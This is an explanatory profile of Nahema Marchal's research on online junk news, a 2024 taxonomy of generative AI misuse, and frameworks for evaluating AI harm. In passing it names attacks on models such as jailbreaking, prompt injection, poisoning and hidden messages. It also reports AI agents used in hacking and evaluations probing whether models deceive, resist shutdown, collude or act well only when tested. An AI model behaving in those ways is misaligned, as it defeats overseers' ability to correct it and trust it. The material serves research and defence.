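# Nahema Marchal on the misuse of generative AI and the evaluation of harm in its social context

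## From online propaganda research to Google DeepMind

Nahema Marchal is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. She studies how people use and misuse generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio, video or code) and how it affects politics and public knowledge. She came to the subject from political science, after researching propaganda and hostility on social media at the University of Oxford.

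Her work addresses a practical problem in AI safety, which is deciding what counts as evidence that a system will do harm. One approach is to test the model by itself, for instance to see whether it can write persuasive falsehoods or find weaknesses in computer code. Marchal and her co-authors argue that such results are incomplete, because harm also depends on the people who use the model and the people its output reaches. Their approach is sociotechnical, meaning they study a technology together with the people and institutions that use it. It informs both a 2024 taxonomy of misuse and a framework for testing AI systems at three levels, from the model up to society. Most of these papers have several authors, and few of the ideas are Marchal's alone.

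Marchal has an undergraduate degree in political science and international relations from the University of Bristol and a master's in political theory from the New School for Social Research in New York. Before her doctorate, she worked as a content editor at Dow Jones Media Group and as a programme officer for non-profit organisations, including the World Policy Institute, according to her profile at the Oxford Internet Institute. She did her doctoral research at that institute, a department of the University of Oxford, and joined its Computational Propaganda Project, which studied how political actors manipulate public opinion over social networks. Her profile from those years already lists the impact of AI on politics and democracy as an interest.

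By 2022 she was at the University of Zurich, according to *Content Moderation As a Political Issue* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2022), a study of the Twitter debate over Donald Trump's ban. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists her under Google DeepMind. She was still there in March 2026, as first author of *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (with Chan and colleagues, 2026).

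### Junk news and the people who respond to it

The Oxford team used "junk news" to mean ideologically extreme, misleading and factually incorrect information. Most of the junk outlets the team found in 2019 sensationalised events that mainstream media had also reported, or spun them to suit a political agenda.

Marchal, Kollanyi and colleagues (2019), in *Junk News During the EU Parliamentary Elections*, measured how much junk news was circulating before that year's European vote. They gathered 584,062 tweets with election hashtags in seven languages, posted by 187,743 users between 5 and 20 April. Of these, 137,658 contained links, which led to 5,774 different sources. Nine multilingual coders classified every source shared at least five times, with two coders working separately on each. The coders labelled nearly 91% of the links. Because they judged outlets rather than individual articles,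 an accurate report on a junk site would still have counted as junk.

For Facebook, the team instead picked the five most popular junk sources and the five most popular professional ones in each language, then counted the likes, shares and comments on what those outlets published between 5 April and 5 May.

| Language | Junk news, % of links on Twitter | Professional news, % of links on Twitter | Facebook interactions per story, junk to professional |
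|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.4 | 20.1 | 4:1 |
| French | 4.0 | 51.5 | 2:1 |
| German | 2.8 | 28.1 | 6:1 |
| Italian | 8.7 | 38.9 | 1:3 |
| Polish | 21.0 | 13.0 | 2:3 |
| Spanish | 1.6 | 44.6 | 1:1 |
| Swedish | 6.7 | 54.8 | 3:1 |
| All seven | 3.6 | 33.9 | – |

Junk news was scarce on Twitter. It outnumbered professional news only under the Polish hashtags, and the Polish and Swedish samples were the smallest of the seven, so their percentages are the least reliable. Foreign interference was even scarcer, with known Russian sites making up less than 1% of traffic in Swedish, French and German. The junk news came mostly from home-grown alternative and partisan outlets, which Marchal described to First Draft, in *5 lessons on information disorder from the EU elections*, as "domestic, hyperpartisan and hybrid sites".

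On Facebook, by contrast, the average story from a popular junk outlet drew more likes, shares and comments than the average professional story in five of the seven languages. The authors put the advantage at between 1.2 and 4 times, but their German averages, 1,973 interactions for junk stories and 315 for professional ones, differ by a factor of about six. Professional outlets still drew more interactions in total, because they publish far more and have more followers. Users shared stories from the Guardian about 3.4 million times in the month, roughly sixteen times the combined figure for the leading junk site in each language. The Guardian published 8,420 articles in that time, while Infowars, the leading English-language junk site, published 102.

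The team also read the twenty junk stories with the most engagement. Nine mentioned Muslims or Islam, and seven mentioned migrants, immigration or refugees. Only four were about Euroscepticism or European leaders and parties, although the stories came out in the weeks before a European election.

How serious the junk news problem seemed depended on what the researchers counted. Junk news made up a small share of links, but its stories often drew many reactions each. The reaction total counted likes, shares and angry comments alike. Neither measure shows that anyone changed their mind or their vote.

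Marchal encountered the same split a year later on YouTube, at the start of the pandemic. In *Coronavirus EXPLAINED*, Marchal and Au (2020) examined what an average user would find when searching the site for information about the virus. They chose four popular British search terms: "coronavirus UK", "coronavirus China", "coronavirus symptoms" and "coronavirus conspiracy". On 20 March 2020 they collected the first twenty results for each term, since users rarely scroll further, and sixty related videos per term, for a total of 320 videos. They reviewed all of them by hand and sorted them into four groups: factual and neutral, personal and testimonial, politicised, and junk or conspiratorial. Their agreement score in test coding was 0.803, where 1 is perfect agreement.

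Less than 2% of the 320 videos made unsubstantiated claims about the origin, spread or cure of the virus. In the search for "coronavirus UK", professional news reports made up 80% of the top twenty results. But junk and highly politicised videos attracted around 9,000 comments per million views, far more than any other type. Two per cent of 320 is only about six videos, so a few busy comment threads could have changed the comment rate for junk considerably, and some commenters may have been objecting to the videos.

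A firmer result was that channels belonging to public health bodies, such as the World Health Organization and Britain's National Health Service, hardly ever appeared. In a press release, *YouTube proving a popular source of reliable information on COVID-19* (2020), the Oxford Internet Institute put official information at 0.3% of the videos, or one video in the sample of 320. News outlets and independent creators ran four-fifths of the channels. Marchal and Au blamed the way YouTube rewards popularity, which they thought had put likability ahead of expertise. This is an interpretation, since their data show only which videos came up and the ranking algorithm is secret.

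In a note to the article, Marchal and Au acknowledge that their sample captures a single moment and doesn't account for how YouTube tailors results to each user. They consider such limits unavoidable in studying sociotechnical systems, where changing technical and social forces together determine what people see.

Marchal gave her own view of the audience that summer in an interview, European Science-Media Hub's *Nahema Marchal* (2020). The interviewer suggested that YouTube's recommendation algorithm was the main problem with disinformation. Marchal agreed that recommendations draw on a user's past behaviour, but called this "far from the only path" to misleading or radicalising material. She argued that YouTube is also a community, where viewers follow creators they like and trust with little regard for accuracy, and some follow a creator because that person poses as an outcast from the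 mainstream. People who want junk content for entertainment or out of curiosity "will always find it" if they know how to look, she said. She did not excuse the platforms, and added that the problem was that the content was there in the first place.

She bases her account of viewers' motives on other scholars' work, chiefly that of the online media researchers Rebecca Lewis and Alice Marwick. The YouTube study could not have tested that account because nobody interviewed the viewers. If she is right, changing the algorithm would do less than advocates of the change hope, because some of the demand would remain.

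The same interview covers a third Oxford project, on how news outlets backed by the governments of China, Iran, Russia and Turkey reported the pandemic. Marchal explained that most of their output was factual, but that they distorted events through what they emphasized, for instance by subtly promoting the idea that Western democracies were in decline. A fact-checker checking each sentence would pass much of this material, which is a problem for any test that examines content one item at a time.

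### Affective polarisation

Marchal's doctoral research was about affective polarisation, which is dislike of, and hostility towards, people on the other political side. It differs from disagreement over policy, because voters who agree on most things can still despise each other's party.

Researchers had mostly measured affective polarization with surveys. In *Be Nice or Leave Me Alone*, Marchal (2021) looked for it in existing conversations on the Reddit forum r/politics. She used computational methods to compare exchanges between users of opposing views with exchanges between users who agreed. Exchanges between users of opposing views were significantly more negative, and they were more likely to break off than to continue when one user spoke badly of the other's political group. When a user said something positive about the opposing side, the reply was more likely to be friendly than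 hostile.

The last finding is the hopeful one, but it shows only that tone and response are correlated on one large forum. Marchal observed these conversations and did not assign anyone to be polite. People who praise their opponents may differ in other ways from people who insult them, and may choose different opponents to talk to. The study therefore does not establish how much a change of tone would change the response.

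Alongside the Reddit research, the Oxford doctoral thesis *Feeling all the (partisan) feels* includes an experiment that exposed people to different kinds of partisan messages online. Only messages that explicitly threatened and devalued the reader's own party influenced affective polarisation. Another study in the thesis, based on British survey data, found less affective polarisation among party supporters who thought they disagreed with their own party on policy.

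Both results depend partly on the reader. An attack on one party threatens only that party's supporters, and how strongly they feel about the other side varies with how closely they agree with their own party. Someone who read only the message could tell that it was hostile, but would need to know the audience to judge its likely effect.

### From social media to AI models

In one of Marchal's first papers at Google DeepMind, Shevlane and colleagues argue that developers should test general-purpose AI systems for dangerous capabilities and for their propensity to use those capabilities harmfully. Marchal is one of the paper's 21 authors. Persuasion and manipulation, one of the nine dangerous capabilities the paper lists, is close to her earlier subject. It covers shaping people's beliefs in conversation or through social media posts, including getting them to believe things that are untrue.

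The authors leave aside "structural risks", which depend especially heavily on how an AI system interacts with social, political and economic forces. They write that model evaluation reveals less about such risks because so much of the cause lies outside the model. They also recommend that evaluation continue after release, since users may find applications that nobody foresaw. Much of Marchal's later work is about these structural risks and unforeseen uses.

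Marchal brought to Google DeepMind a preference for evidence from real use. At Oxford she had studied links that people shared and videos that YouTube returned, and the 2024 misuse taxonomy likewise draws on reported cases. She also continued to pay attention to audiences, and the three-level framework for testing AI devotes one level to the people who use a system. The term "socio-technical" recurs in her work as well. Her 2020 author note listed "the implications of socio-technical systems for public life" among her interests, and six years later Marchal and colleagues describe their method as a "socio-technical and normative lens", by which they mean studying how AI systems are likely to interact with the surroundings in which people put them, before those arrangements become hard to change.

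As Marchal moved into AI research, AI output was also appearing among the kinds of news links and search results she had once sorted. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI now writes all or part of about 9% of the news articles published in the United States. They also describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as rivals to search engines for questions that call for synthesis.

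The Oxford methods only partly apply to chatbots, however. When those studies were done, outside researchers could collect tweets, Reddit threads and YouTube search results. Conversations with a chatbot are usually visible only to the user and the company that runs it, so outside researchers studying misuse have to rely largely on cases that become public.

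## How people misuse generative AI: the 2024 taxonomy

In *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), Marchal's main paper on misuse, she, Rachel Xu and four colleagues sorted nearly 200 public cases of this kind by what people did with AI tools and what they wanted. Marchal and Xu contributed equally, and the six came from Google DeepMind, Google's security think tank Jigsaw and its charitable arm, Google.org. Earlier researchers had mostly worked from hypothetical scenarios. Several databases of real AI incidents existed, but their compilers focused more on the harm done than on how people had caused it.

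Marchal and her co-authors define misuse as the "deliberate use of generative AI tools by individuals and organisations" in ways that may cause harm, and they also include attacks on the AI systems themselves. They leave out accidents and malfunctions, such as a chatbot inventing a fact, where no identifiable person is responsible. Because the harm only has to be possible, the definition is broad enough to include satirical fakes and the work of security researchers who break a model's safeguards to show that it can be done.

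### Collecting and coding the cases

The team first drew up a provisional list of tactics from academic papers and reports on malicious uses of generative AI. They then collected media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. Some came from a proprietary monitoring tool that gathers material from millions of sources, including X, Reddit, blogs and news outlets. The team found others by hand, searching for the names of AI models paired with words such as "harm", "fake" and "victim". After they removed duplicates and irrelevant items, 191 cases remained.

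Two authors read each report separately and noted the tactics in it. They settled disagreements by discussion and revised the categories as new patterns appeared. Where the reporting allowed, they also noted who was responsible, whom they targeted and what they wanted. News stories rarely establish a person's motive, and the authors call their reading of it "an educated guess". They assigned each case one main goal but recorded every tactic they found.

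Outsiders cannot easily repeat this work because the monitoring tool is proprietary. The paper also gives no score for how often the two coders agreed, although Marchal reported one in the YouTube study.

Relying on press coverage is a bigger problem. Marchal and her co-authors acknowledge that journalists favour sensational incidents and that companies may keep attacks private. This affects some kinds of misuse more than others. People make a fake video of a politician so that others will see it, whereas someone who uses AI to disguise malicious code hopes that nobody will notice. A collection of news stories will therefore include many fake videos and very few cases of disguised code, whatever the true proportions. Marchal and her co-authors would like a system for sharing anonymised incident data, like the aviation industry's.

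### Exploiting a system and attacking it

Most of the tactics in the taxonomy exploit what generative AI does well, such as producing realistic content quickly for people with no technical training. The taxonomy lists ten tactics of this kind. The counts below come from the paper's table of tactics and goals, in which one case can appear several times.

| Tactic | What the person does | Times recorded |
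|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Assumes a real person's identity and acts in their name | 55 |
| Scaling and amplification | Automates or multiplies the production and spread of content | 34 |
| Sockpuppeting | Creates invented people or accounts | 31 |
| Falsification | Fabricates evidence, such as documents or pictures of events | 29 |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Makes sexual material using an adult's likeness | 22 |
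| Appropriated likeness | Uses or alters a real person's likeness, for example in a photograph | 20 |
| Intellectual property infringement | Uses someone's creative work without permission | 11 |
| Child sexual abuse material | Makes sexual material depicting children | 9 |
| Targeting and personalisation | Tailors content to particular people | 5 |
| Counterfeit | Imitates a work, brand or style and passes it off as genuine | 3 |

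The taxonomy distinguishes tactics that depict people by whether the person is real or invented, whether the depiction is static or interacts in real time, and how the user uses it. It keeps sexual material separate because the people who enforce platform rules generally treat it as a violation regardless of how anyone uses it.

The remaining tactics are attacks on AI systems. The authors count eight in their text but list nine in their table. Six concern the model:

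- prompt injection, which is manipulating a model's instructions to get unintended output
- adversarial input, which is altering the data given to a model so that it makes errors
- jailbreaking, which is bypassing a model's safety restrictions
- model diversion, which is repurposing a model against its developer's intentions
- model extraction, which is obtaining the inner workings of a proprietary model
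- steganography, which is hiding messages in a model's output

The other three concern training data. Poisoning corrupts the data, privacy compromise reveals personal information in it, and data exfiltration takes the data illicitly. The categories overlap, since Marchal and her colleagues describe prompt injection as a form of adversarial input but count the two separately.

### Coding the video-call fraud

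In *Mapping the misuse of generative AI*, a blog post about the research, Marchal and Xu (2024) give an example from early 2024 in which fraudsters tricked a finance worker at an international company into transferring a reported HK$200 million (about US$26 million) after a video meeting. Everyone else in the meeting, including the apparent chief financial officer, was a computer-generated impostor.

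The case is misuse because the fraudsters acted deliberately, and it is exploitation because they used video generation for its ordinary purpose and did not attack the model. The figures on screen represented real colleagues, which rules out sockpuppeting, and they interacted with the victim live, which rules out appropriated likeness. Because they also gave instructions in those colleagues' names, the tactic is impersonation. The medium is video and the goal is scam and fraud. Marchal and her co-authors call a recurring combination of goal, tactic, use and target a strategy. This case belongs under phishing scams, which include impersonating a senior colleague to steal money. Impersonation for fraud is the most common pairing in their data, with 22 entries.

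A test of the video generator could have shown that it produced convincing faces, but not whether an employee would trust a meeting full of familiar faces or what checks the company made before it sent the money. Marchal and her co-authors similarly write that such scams exploit a person's reasonable expectation that what they see is authentic.

### Who wanted what

In nearly nine in ten documented cases, people exploited an AI tool's ordinary capabilities. The most common goal was manipulating opinion, at 27%, followed by profit at 21%, fraud at 18% and harassment at 6%.

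These percentages match shares of the 249 pairings of a tactic with a goal in Marchal and colleagues' table, where a case with two tactics counts twice. Of those pairings, 66 (26.5%) belong to opinion manipulation and 219 (88%) are exploitation. Marchal and colleagues nevertheless call the percentages shares of reported cases, and Iyer (2024) repeated that description in *Researchers Develop Taxonomy of Generative AI Misuse From Real World Data*.

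Counting each case once might have put fraud ahead of profit in the ranking. Many of the profit schemes combined tactics, for instance by fabricating articles and then mass-producing them, while impersonation alone makes up almost half of the fraud entries. Opinion manipulation accounts for at most 66 of the 191 cases, or 35%, but nobody can work out the exact share from the published table.

In the political cases, people mostly generated emotive images of divisive subjects such as war, unrest and economic decline. Party staff in the United States, Canada and New Zealand used scenes of urban decay and homelessness in campaign material, and state-backed groups made similar images. Others faked recordings of politicians, including one of Vladimir Putin declaring martial law. People seeking profit filled shopping sites with cheap AI-written books and articles, or sold sexual images of celebrities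 and offered to "undress" people in photographs for a fee. Most of the harassment cases also involved sexual images. The targets were women and girls, including high school students bullied by their classmates.

Marchal and her co-authors recorded 30 attacks on AI systems, of which 28 were research demonstrations. The other two were a tool that lets artists poison images to spoil any model trained on them without permission, and a chatbot with no content restrictions. Marchal told the Financial Times, in *Political deepfakes top list of malicious AI use, DeepMind finds* (2024), that people had understandably worried about sophisticated cyberattacks, "whereas what we saw were fairly common misuses".

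The qualification "what we saw" matters because Marchal and her co-authors warn that attacks on models may go unreported, so two is a minimum. The study shows only that simple misuse was the most reported threat, so Iyer overstated the finding when he called it the most prevalent.

Even the visible kinds of misuse are probably far more common than the counts suggest. 404 Media, a technology news site whose articles were among the study's sources, objected that one news story about intimate imagery can represent many separate abuses. It had reported on one Patreon user who made 53,190 non-consensual images of celebrities. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research by more than 100 experts, supports the objection. It cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them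 without consent. That is about 350 people, more than all the cases in the taxonomy. The 22 entries for this tactic show what people use it for, but not how widespread it is.

Marchal and Xu also acknowledge in their blog post that the study did not compare AI with older methods of manipulation such as image editing. They thought, based on anecdotal evidence, that the older methods were still more common.

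### Deception within the rules

Many of the people in the dataset were not obviously malicious. Marchal and her co-authors classify opinion manipulation, profit, reach, parody and subversion (opposing the powerful) as goals that someone can pursue without meaning harm. Together these make up 132 of the 249 entries, or 53%.

Some of these people deceived others without explicitly breaking an AI company's rules. Consultants for a Philadelphia sheriff's campaign generated favourable news stories for its website. Politicians used copies of their own voices to address voters in languages they might not speak, and did not always disclose that they had done so. In February 2024 two activist groups lobbied Congress for gun control by recreating the voices of people killed in shootings, who could not consent to this use.

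This finding is the least expected in the paper, and it is awkward for AI companies because a filter that blocks forbidden requests will not stop a permitted one. Whether a generated voice is deceptive can also depend on what the listener knows. Marchal and her colleagues argue that undisclosed AI use in political campaigning and advocacy undermines public trust, because people struggle to tell real portrayals from manufactured ones. They also fear that mass-produced, low-quality AI content will make people more sceptical of all digital information and leave them with too much to verify. Prominent people can also dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated, which is known as the "liar's dividend". The researchers had seen cases of this, but the wider loss of trust is a prediction, since none of their data measure what audiences believed.

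404 Media drew a harsher conclusion from the same finding, arguing that if people cause harm by using the tools as intended, the harm is "a feature, not a bug". It also complained that the authors, who all worked for Google, left out the company's role in developing and promoting such tools.

The complaint has some merit. Marchal and her colleagues say they recorded which AI tools people had misused, where reports named them, but they publish results by medium and not by product, so readers cannot see how often Google's own models were involved. They do acknowledge an underlying conflict, which is that many common forms of misuse depend on abilities developers are working hard to improve, such as photorealism.

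### The proposed remedies

For intimate imagery, Marchal and her co-authors point to technical safeguards, such as removing harmful material from training data and blocking certain requests. For scams and deceptive portrayals, which exploit people's trust, they want measures aimed at users as well. Their main example is prebunking, or teaching people to recognise a manipulative technique before they encounter it. They expect watermarks and detection software to help, but think determined people will find ways round them. They say restrictions on particular capabilities or uses may be justified where the risk is high and other measures are not enough.

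Marchal and her co-authors recommend prebunking, which one of their own organisations, Jigsaw, had already been promoting with videos. They cite research showing that it makes people more resistant to misinformation. It cannot help everyone, though, because a victim of fake intimate imagery suffers even if every viewer knows that the picture is fake.

Restricting capabilities would burden AI companies more, and the authors give it only a sentence, without saying which capabilities they mean or how high the risk would have to be. Disclosure rules are a milder option that suits cases of undisclosed political use. Marchal and Xu report that YouTube now requires creators to label realistic synthetic material, and that Google requires the same of election advertisers. Labels also have limits. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, people correctly identified 10.7% of AI-generated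 videos without warnings and only 21.6% with them.

### The low-tech finding in 2025 and 2026

The dataset covers only fourteen months, and Marchal and her co-authors expected misuse to change as models improved. Since then, AI companies have published regular reports on how criminals and governments use their products. The companies can see activity that never reaches the press, but they choose which cases to publish and cannot monitor models that people run on their own computers.

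Their reports suggest that fraud and propaganda have changed little. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people adding AI to their existing methods, including a scam network, apparently based in Cambodia, that wanted fewer errors. Seven of the eight case studies in the company's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, are scams or covert influence operations. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in August the company banned accounts behind romance fraud, fake investments and scams involving fake police.

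Even elaborate propaganda campaigns have relied heavily on human work. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives set up to influence Latin American politics. They used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, but much of what the centre published was apparently original research by local staff who did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that another Russian campaign, built around a website of copied academic work, seems to have reached relatively small audiences. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated. Although opinion manipulation may have been the most common goal in the 2024 data, it was not necessarily the most effective.

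Hacking has changed much more. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese-backed group had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 companies and had succeeded in a few cases. AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at four to six points in each attempt, according to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026* (2025). When Bengio and colleagues published their review in February 2026, nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish.

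That May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first case it had found of criminals with an exploit that was probably developed with AI and targeted a previously unknown software flaw. By November, Google was saying that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) describes a system that Google's researchers found on an exposed server, alongside data stolen from victims. The system could find weaknesses that companies had not yet fixed and try to exploit them without a person directing each step. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had breached, and said that some AI-generated exploits failed.

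The finding about low-tech misuse still partly holds. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, said that attackers mostly still go after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". AI has made an old method easier to use, as it did with the impersonation scams of 2024.

The figure of two real-world attacks on AI systems is out of date. Google (2026) reported in February that private companies and others around the world were frequently trying to extract its models, although it had seen no direct attacks on leading models by the advanced groups usually linked to states. In May its threat group described criminals attacking AI software to get into the wider networks of the organisations using it. Extraction attempts are visible mainly to the company that owns the model, so a search of news reports could easily have missed them even in 2024.

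The term "low-tech" has also become harder to apply. In 2024 it described both the person, who needed little expertise, and the act, which was usually simple. With an autonomous hacking tool, someone with limited skills can now start a technically complex attack, a concern Townsend (2026) also reports in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. Tests of what a model can do are therefore a better guide to harm from hacking than the 2024 cases suggested, but they are less useful for fraud and propaganda, which still fail unless someone believes them.

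## Testing AI systems for harm: capabilities, users and society

If propaganda fails unless someone believes it, a safety test that examines only a model's output cannot fully assess the harm. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) proposed a way to test what happens beyond the output. Marchal is third of the paper's thirteen authors, all at Google DeepMind.

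Weidinger and colleagues took their approach to evaluation from safety engineering. Engineers in industries with hazardous materials used to check each component separately and judge the whole system by the combined results. This works for a confined process, but it fails when people and software interact freely, because the interaction itself can cause harm. Weidinger and colleagues therefore sort evaluations into three layers, each covering more of a system's surroundings than the one before.

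| Layer | What evaluators examine | Main methods | Who is best placed to lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Outputs, training data, filters | Human annotation, benchmarks, adversarial testing | The developer of the model |
| Human interaction | People using the system and its effects on them | Behavioural experiments, user research, monitoring of real use | The developer of the application |
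| Systemic impact | Society, institutions, the economy, the environment | Pilot studies, impact assessments, forecasts | Governments and other outside bodies |

Responsibility overlaps in practice because one company often builds both the model and the application. The layers also do not have to be evaluated in order. Before release, a developer can inspect training data, run a psychology experiment and study how a comparable technology affected the economy.

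### What each layer measures and misses

Capability evaluation tests the system by itself. Human annotators judge outputs against a set of rules, benchmarks score the system on fixed tasks, and adversarial testers try to provoke harmful output. Benchmarks are cheap enough to run throughout training, but they may not measure what their names suggest. One measure of harmful stereotyping included the innocuous word pair "Norwegian" and "salmon". The answers may also have been in the system's training data. Annotators rarely represent the wider population, and developers who merge their ratings into a single label can lose minority views. Adversarial testers find only the failures they think to look for, and others typically emerge after public release. Even a flawless capability test would not cover who uses the system and for what purpose.

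Human interaction evaluation supplies some of that context. An experiment can test cause and effect, for instance whether humanlike features lead people to trust a chatbot too much. But laboratory tasks may not resemble ordinary use, and participants are often white, educated and from rich democracies. A small study can also miss a weak effect that would matter across millions of users. User research in a real setting, such as a hospital, is closer to ordinary use, but its findings may not apply to another product. Companies can also monitor how people use a system after release, though this seldom shows why they behave as they do.

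Systemic impact evaluation covers effects that emerge only at scale. In a pilot study, an institution adopts a system while researchers watch what changes. The results may not hold elsewhere, and mass adoption can cancel an effect that appeared in a small trial. Impact assessments after release can track indicators such as employment, but it is hard to establish causes this way, and the findings come too late to guide development. Forecasts come early enough but depend heavily on their assumptions. For example, an economist may show that a model can do many of a job's tasks without knowing whether the worker will become more productive or unemployed.

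### False information at each layer

Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation, the subject closest to Marchal's earlier research, as an example. At the capability layer, evaluators can compare a system's statements with a source such as Wikipedia, or count how often it repeats common falsehoods. But accuracy is a poor proxy for harm. A video of a cat scuba diving is false, but hardly anyone will believe it, while a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone attaches a false claim to it. Evaluators therefore also need to measure how credible an output looks. Automated scores compare generated images with real ones, but critics have found that some match human judgements poorly. Weidinger and colleagues would also like fact-checkers and journalists to help judge which outputs are politically sensitive, such as a fake video of police brutality shortly before an election.

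At the human interaction layer, researchers ask whether people can recognise synthetic content and whether it changes their beliefs. Several studies that Weidinger and colleagues cite found that AI-generated misinformation deceives people more easily than human-written misinformation. Researchers also need to check whether people stop believing true information, and whether a remedy has side effects. For example, labelling some content as fake can make people more confident in unlabelled content, an effect researchers would miss if they asked only about the labelled items.

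Evaluations at the systemic layer measure public trust in the media and the amount of false AI-generated content in circulation. The paper's examples of how to do this come mostly from older research. One study estimated the share of fake news in everything Americans watched and read on phones, computers and television, a method that others could extend to AI-generated content. Another linked digital media use to low political trust. Neither study measured the effect of generative AI.

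Results at different layers can differ. A more accurate system might mislead more people than an error-prone one if its users don't check what they read and the error-prone system's users do. This is a good reason to test all three layers, although Weidinger and colleagues did not test an actual system this way.

### What evaluators were testing in 2023

To see how much of this work existed, the authors and their reviewers collected every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of up to 10 October 2023. They included a method only if someone had published results from using it on a generative system. They then sorted the evaluations by layer, by output type and by six areas of harm.

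Three-quarters of the evaluations tested text. Only four tested audio, and the authors found none that tested video. A few months later, fraudsters staged the fake video meeting described in the misuse taxonomy. Most evaluations were at the capability layer, and few tested human interaction or systemic impact. Coverage was especially limited for privacy and dangerous information, human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

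Even commonly tested harms had gaps in coverage. The paper found 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping, but 60 covered only text and 17% dealt with bias about gender and occupation. It also found that developers often reuse existing tests for new kinds of systems, so a narrow early definition of bias can persist for years. Researchers first built two of the common tests of gender bias for the specific language-processing problem of working out whom a pronoun refers to.

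The authors acknowledge that the counts are incomplete, because the search depended on what one group of people knew. Requiring published results also probably affected the layers unequally. Technology companies routinely run user tests to improve their products but seldom publish them, so there may have been more human interaction testing than the review could find. The gap in public evidence was still real, because outsiders could not have used unpublished results to judge a system's safety.

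### Testing for extreme risks

Five months earlier, Shevlane and colleagues had started with extreme risks, which they define as those whose harm would be very large even relative to the scale of the model's deployment. Their examples include tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and severe disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states.

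Tests of dangerous capabilities check whether a model could cause such harm. Besides persuasion, the paper lists hacking, deception, acquiring weapons and building new AI systems. In a Google DeepMind test called "Make-me-say", a model has to get an unsuspecting conversation partner to say a chosen word. The Alignment Research Center, an outside evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for "self-proliferation", which includes breaking out of its environment and acquiring the money and computing power to run other AI systems.

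Alignment evaluations test how prone a model is to do harm, including whether it pursues goals its developer did not give it, resists being shut down, colludes with other AI systems or gives in to malicious users. Shevlane and colleagues expect these tests to be the hardest to build. A model may say it does not mind being shut down but try to prevent it when it has a real opportunity. The researchers recommend testing in many settings, including traps that tempt a model to misbehave, and studying the model's internal workings.

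Test results should affect decisions from the start. Before a large training run, developers would test smaller models for warning signs and try to predict how the bigger one will behave. They would repeat the tests during training, and after a worrying result they could pause, change their methods or train a weaker model. They would release the model gradually, widening access as evidence of safety accumulated, and could still withdraw it later. The authors also want developers to report results to outsiders and to protect dangerous models from theft. In a mature system, a risky training run might need approval from an auditor or regulator.

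The paper acknowledges that such tests can miss some risks. A model might become more dangerous when it gains access to tools that do not exist yet, or society might be less resilient than expected. Models can also have abilities that nobody has noticed. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. A model might also behave well only because it can tell it is being tested. If developers train models to pass known tests, good scores will stop being evidence of safety, and a company that trusts the scores too much could release a dangerous model.

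### Where the approaches meet and compete

Weidinger and colleagues use dangerous biological information as an example of how extreme risks fit into the three-layer framework. A capability test can show whether a model produces such information, a human interaction test can show how easily someone could act on it, and a systemic study can show how a resulting hazard might spread. Both papers treat capability tests as necessary but insufficient.

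They differ over what to do when the context is unknown. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. This is a reasonable precaution against an irreversible disaster. It works less well for common harms, because almost any capable model could help a fraudster, and developers would still need to know how often that happens and which safeguards reduce it.

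Shevlane and colleagues also draw the boundary too sharply. They leave out structural risks, but their examples of extreme harm include a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse. No test of a model alone could detect such erosion, so applying their definition requires evidence from the systemic layer.

Both kinds of testing need specialists, computing power and pre-release access to models. Shevlane and colleagues can point out that very few evaluations in 2023 dealt with catastrophe, although 36% of AI researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could plausibly cause one at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, while Weidinger and colleagues can cite areas of existing harm that nobody was measuring. Neither paper explains how to divide a limited budget between the two kinds of testing. Release deadlines favour capability tests, because a company can finish them before launch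 but cannot measure a change in public trust until people have used the product.

*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), by Marchal's colleagues Weidinger, Barnhart and others, describes how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models. Marchal was not an author. The company assessed established harms, such as bias and threats to child safety, alongside emerging ones, such as help with biological weapons, because the methods and review procedures were largely the same. Development teams ran some tests repeatedly to improve the model. Before release, other staff ran "assurance evaluations" with prompts that the developers had not seen, which made it harder to train the model specifically to pass. Outside organisations also tested the model.

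The authors support experiments with users and studies of wider effects, but most of the Gemini testing they describe examined the model's outputs, often with computer-graded benchmarks. In the 2023 framework's terms, Google DeepMind had brought the two research communities together mainly at the capability layer.

### Cost, delay and attribution

Weidinger and colleagues concede that experiments with people require time, money and unusual expertise, and may expose participants to harm. They propose combining methods. Developers can run cheap automated tests often and use slower studies to check whether the scores reflect what happens in real life. Many companies already have user-testing teams, which could look for harm as well as for ways to improve a product.

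Delay is harder to avoid. The authors cite the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to change before anyone understands its effects. The dilemma applies less to software because developers can update it after release. But an update cannot undo harm that has already happened, so late evidence is more useful for gradual harms than for sudden ones.

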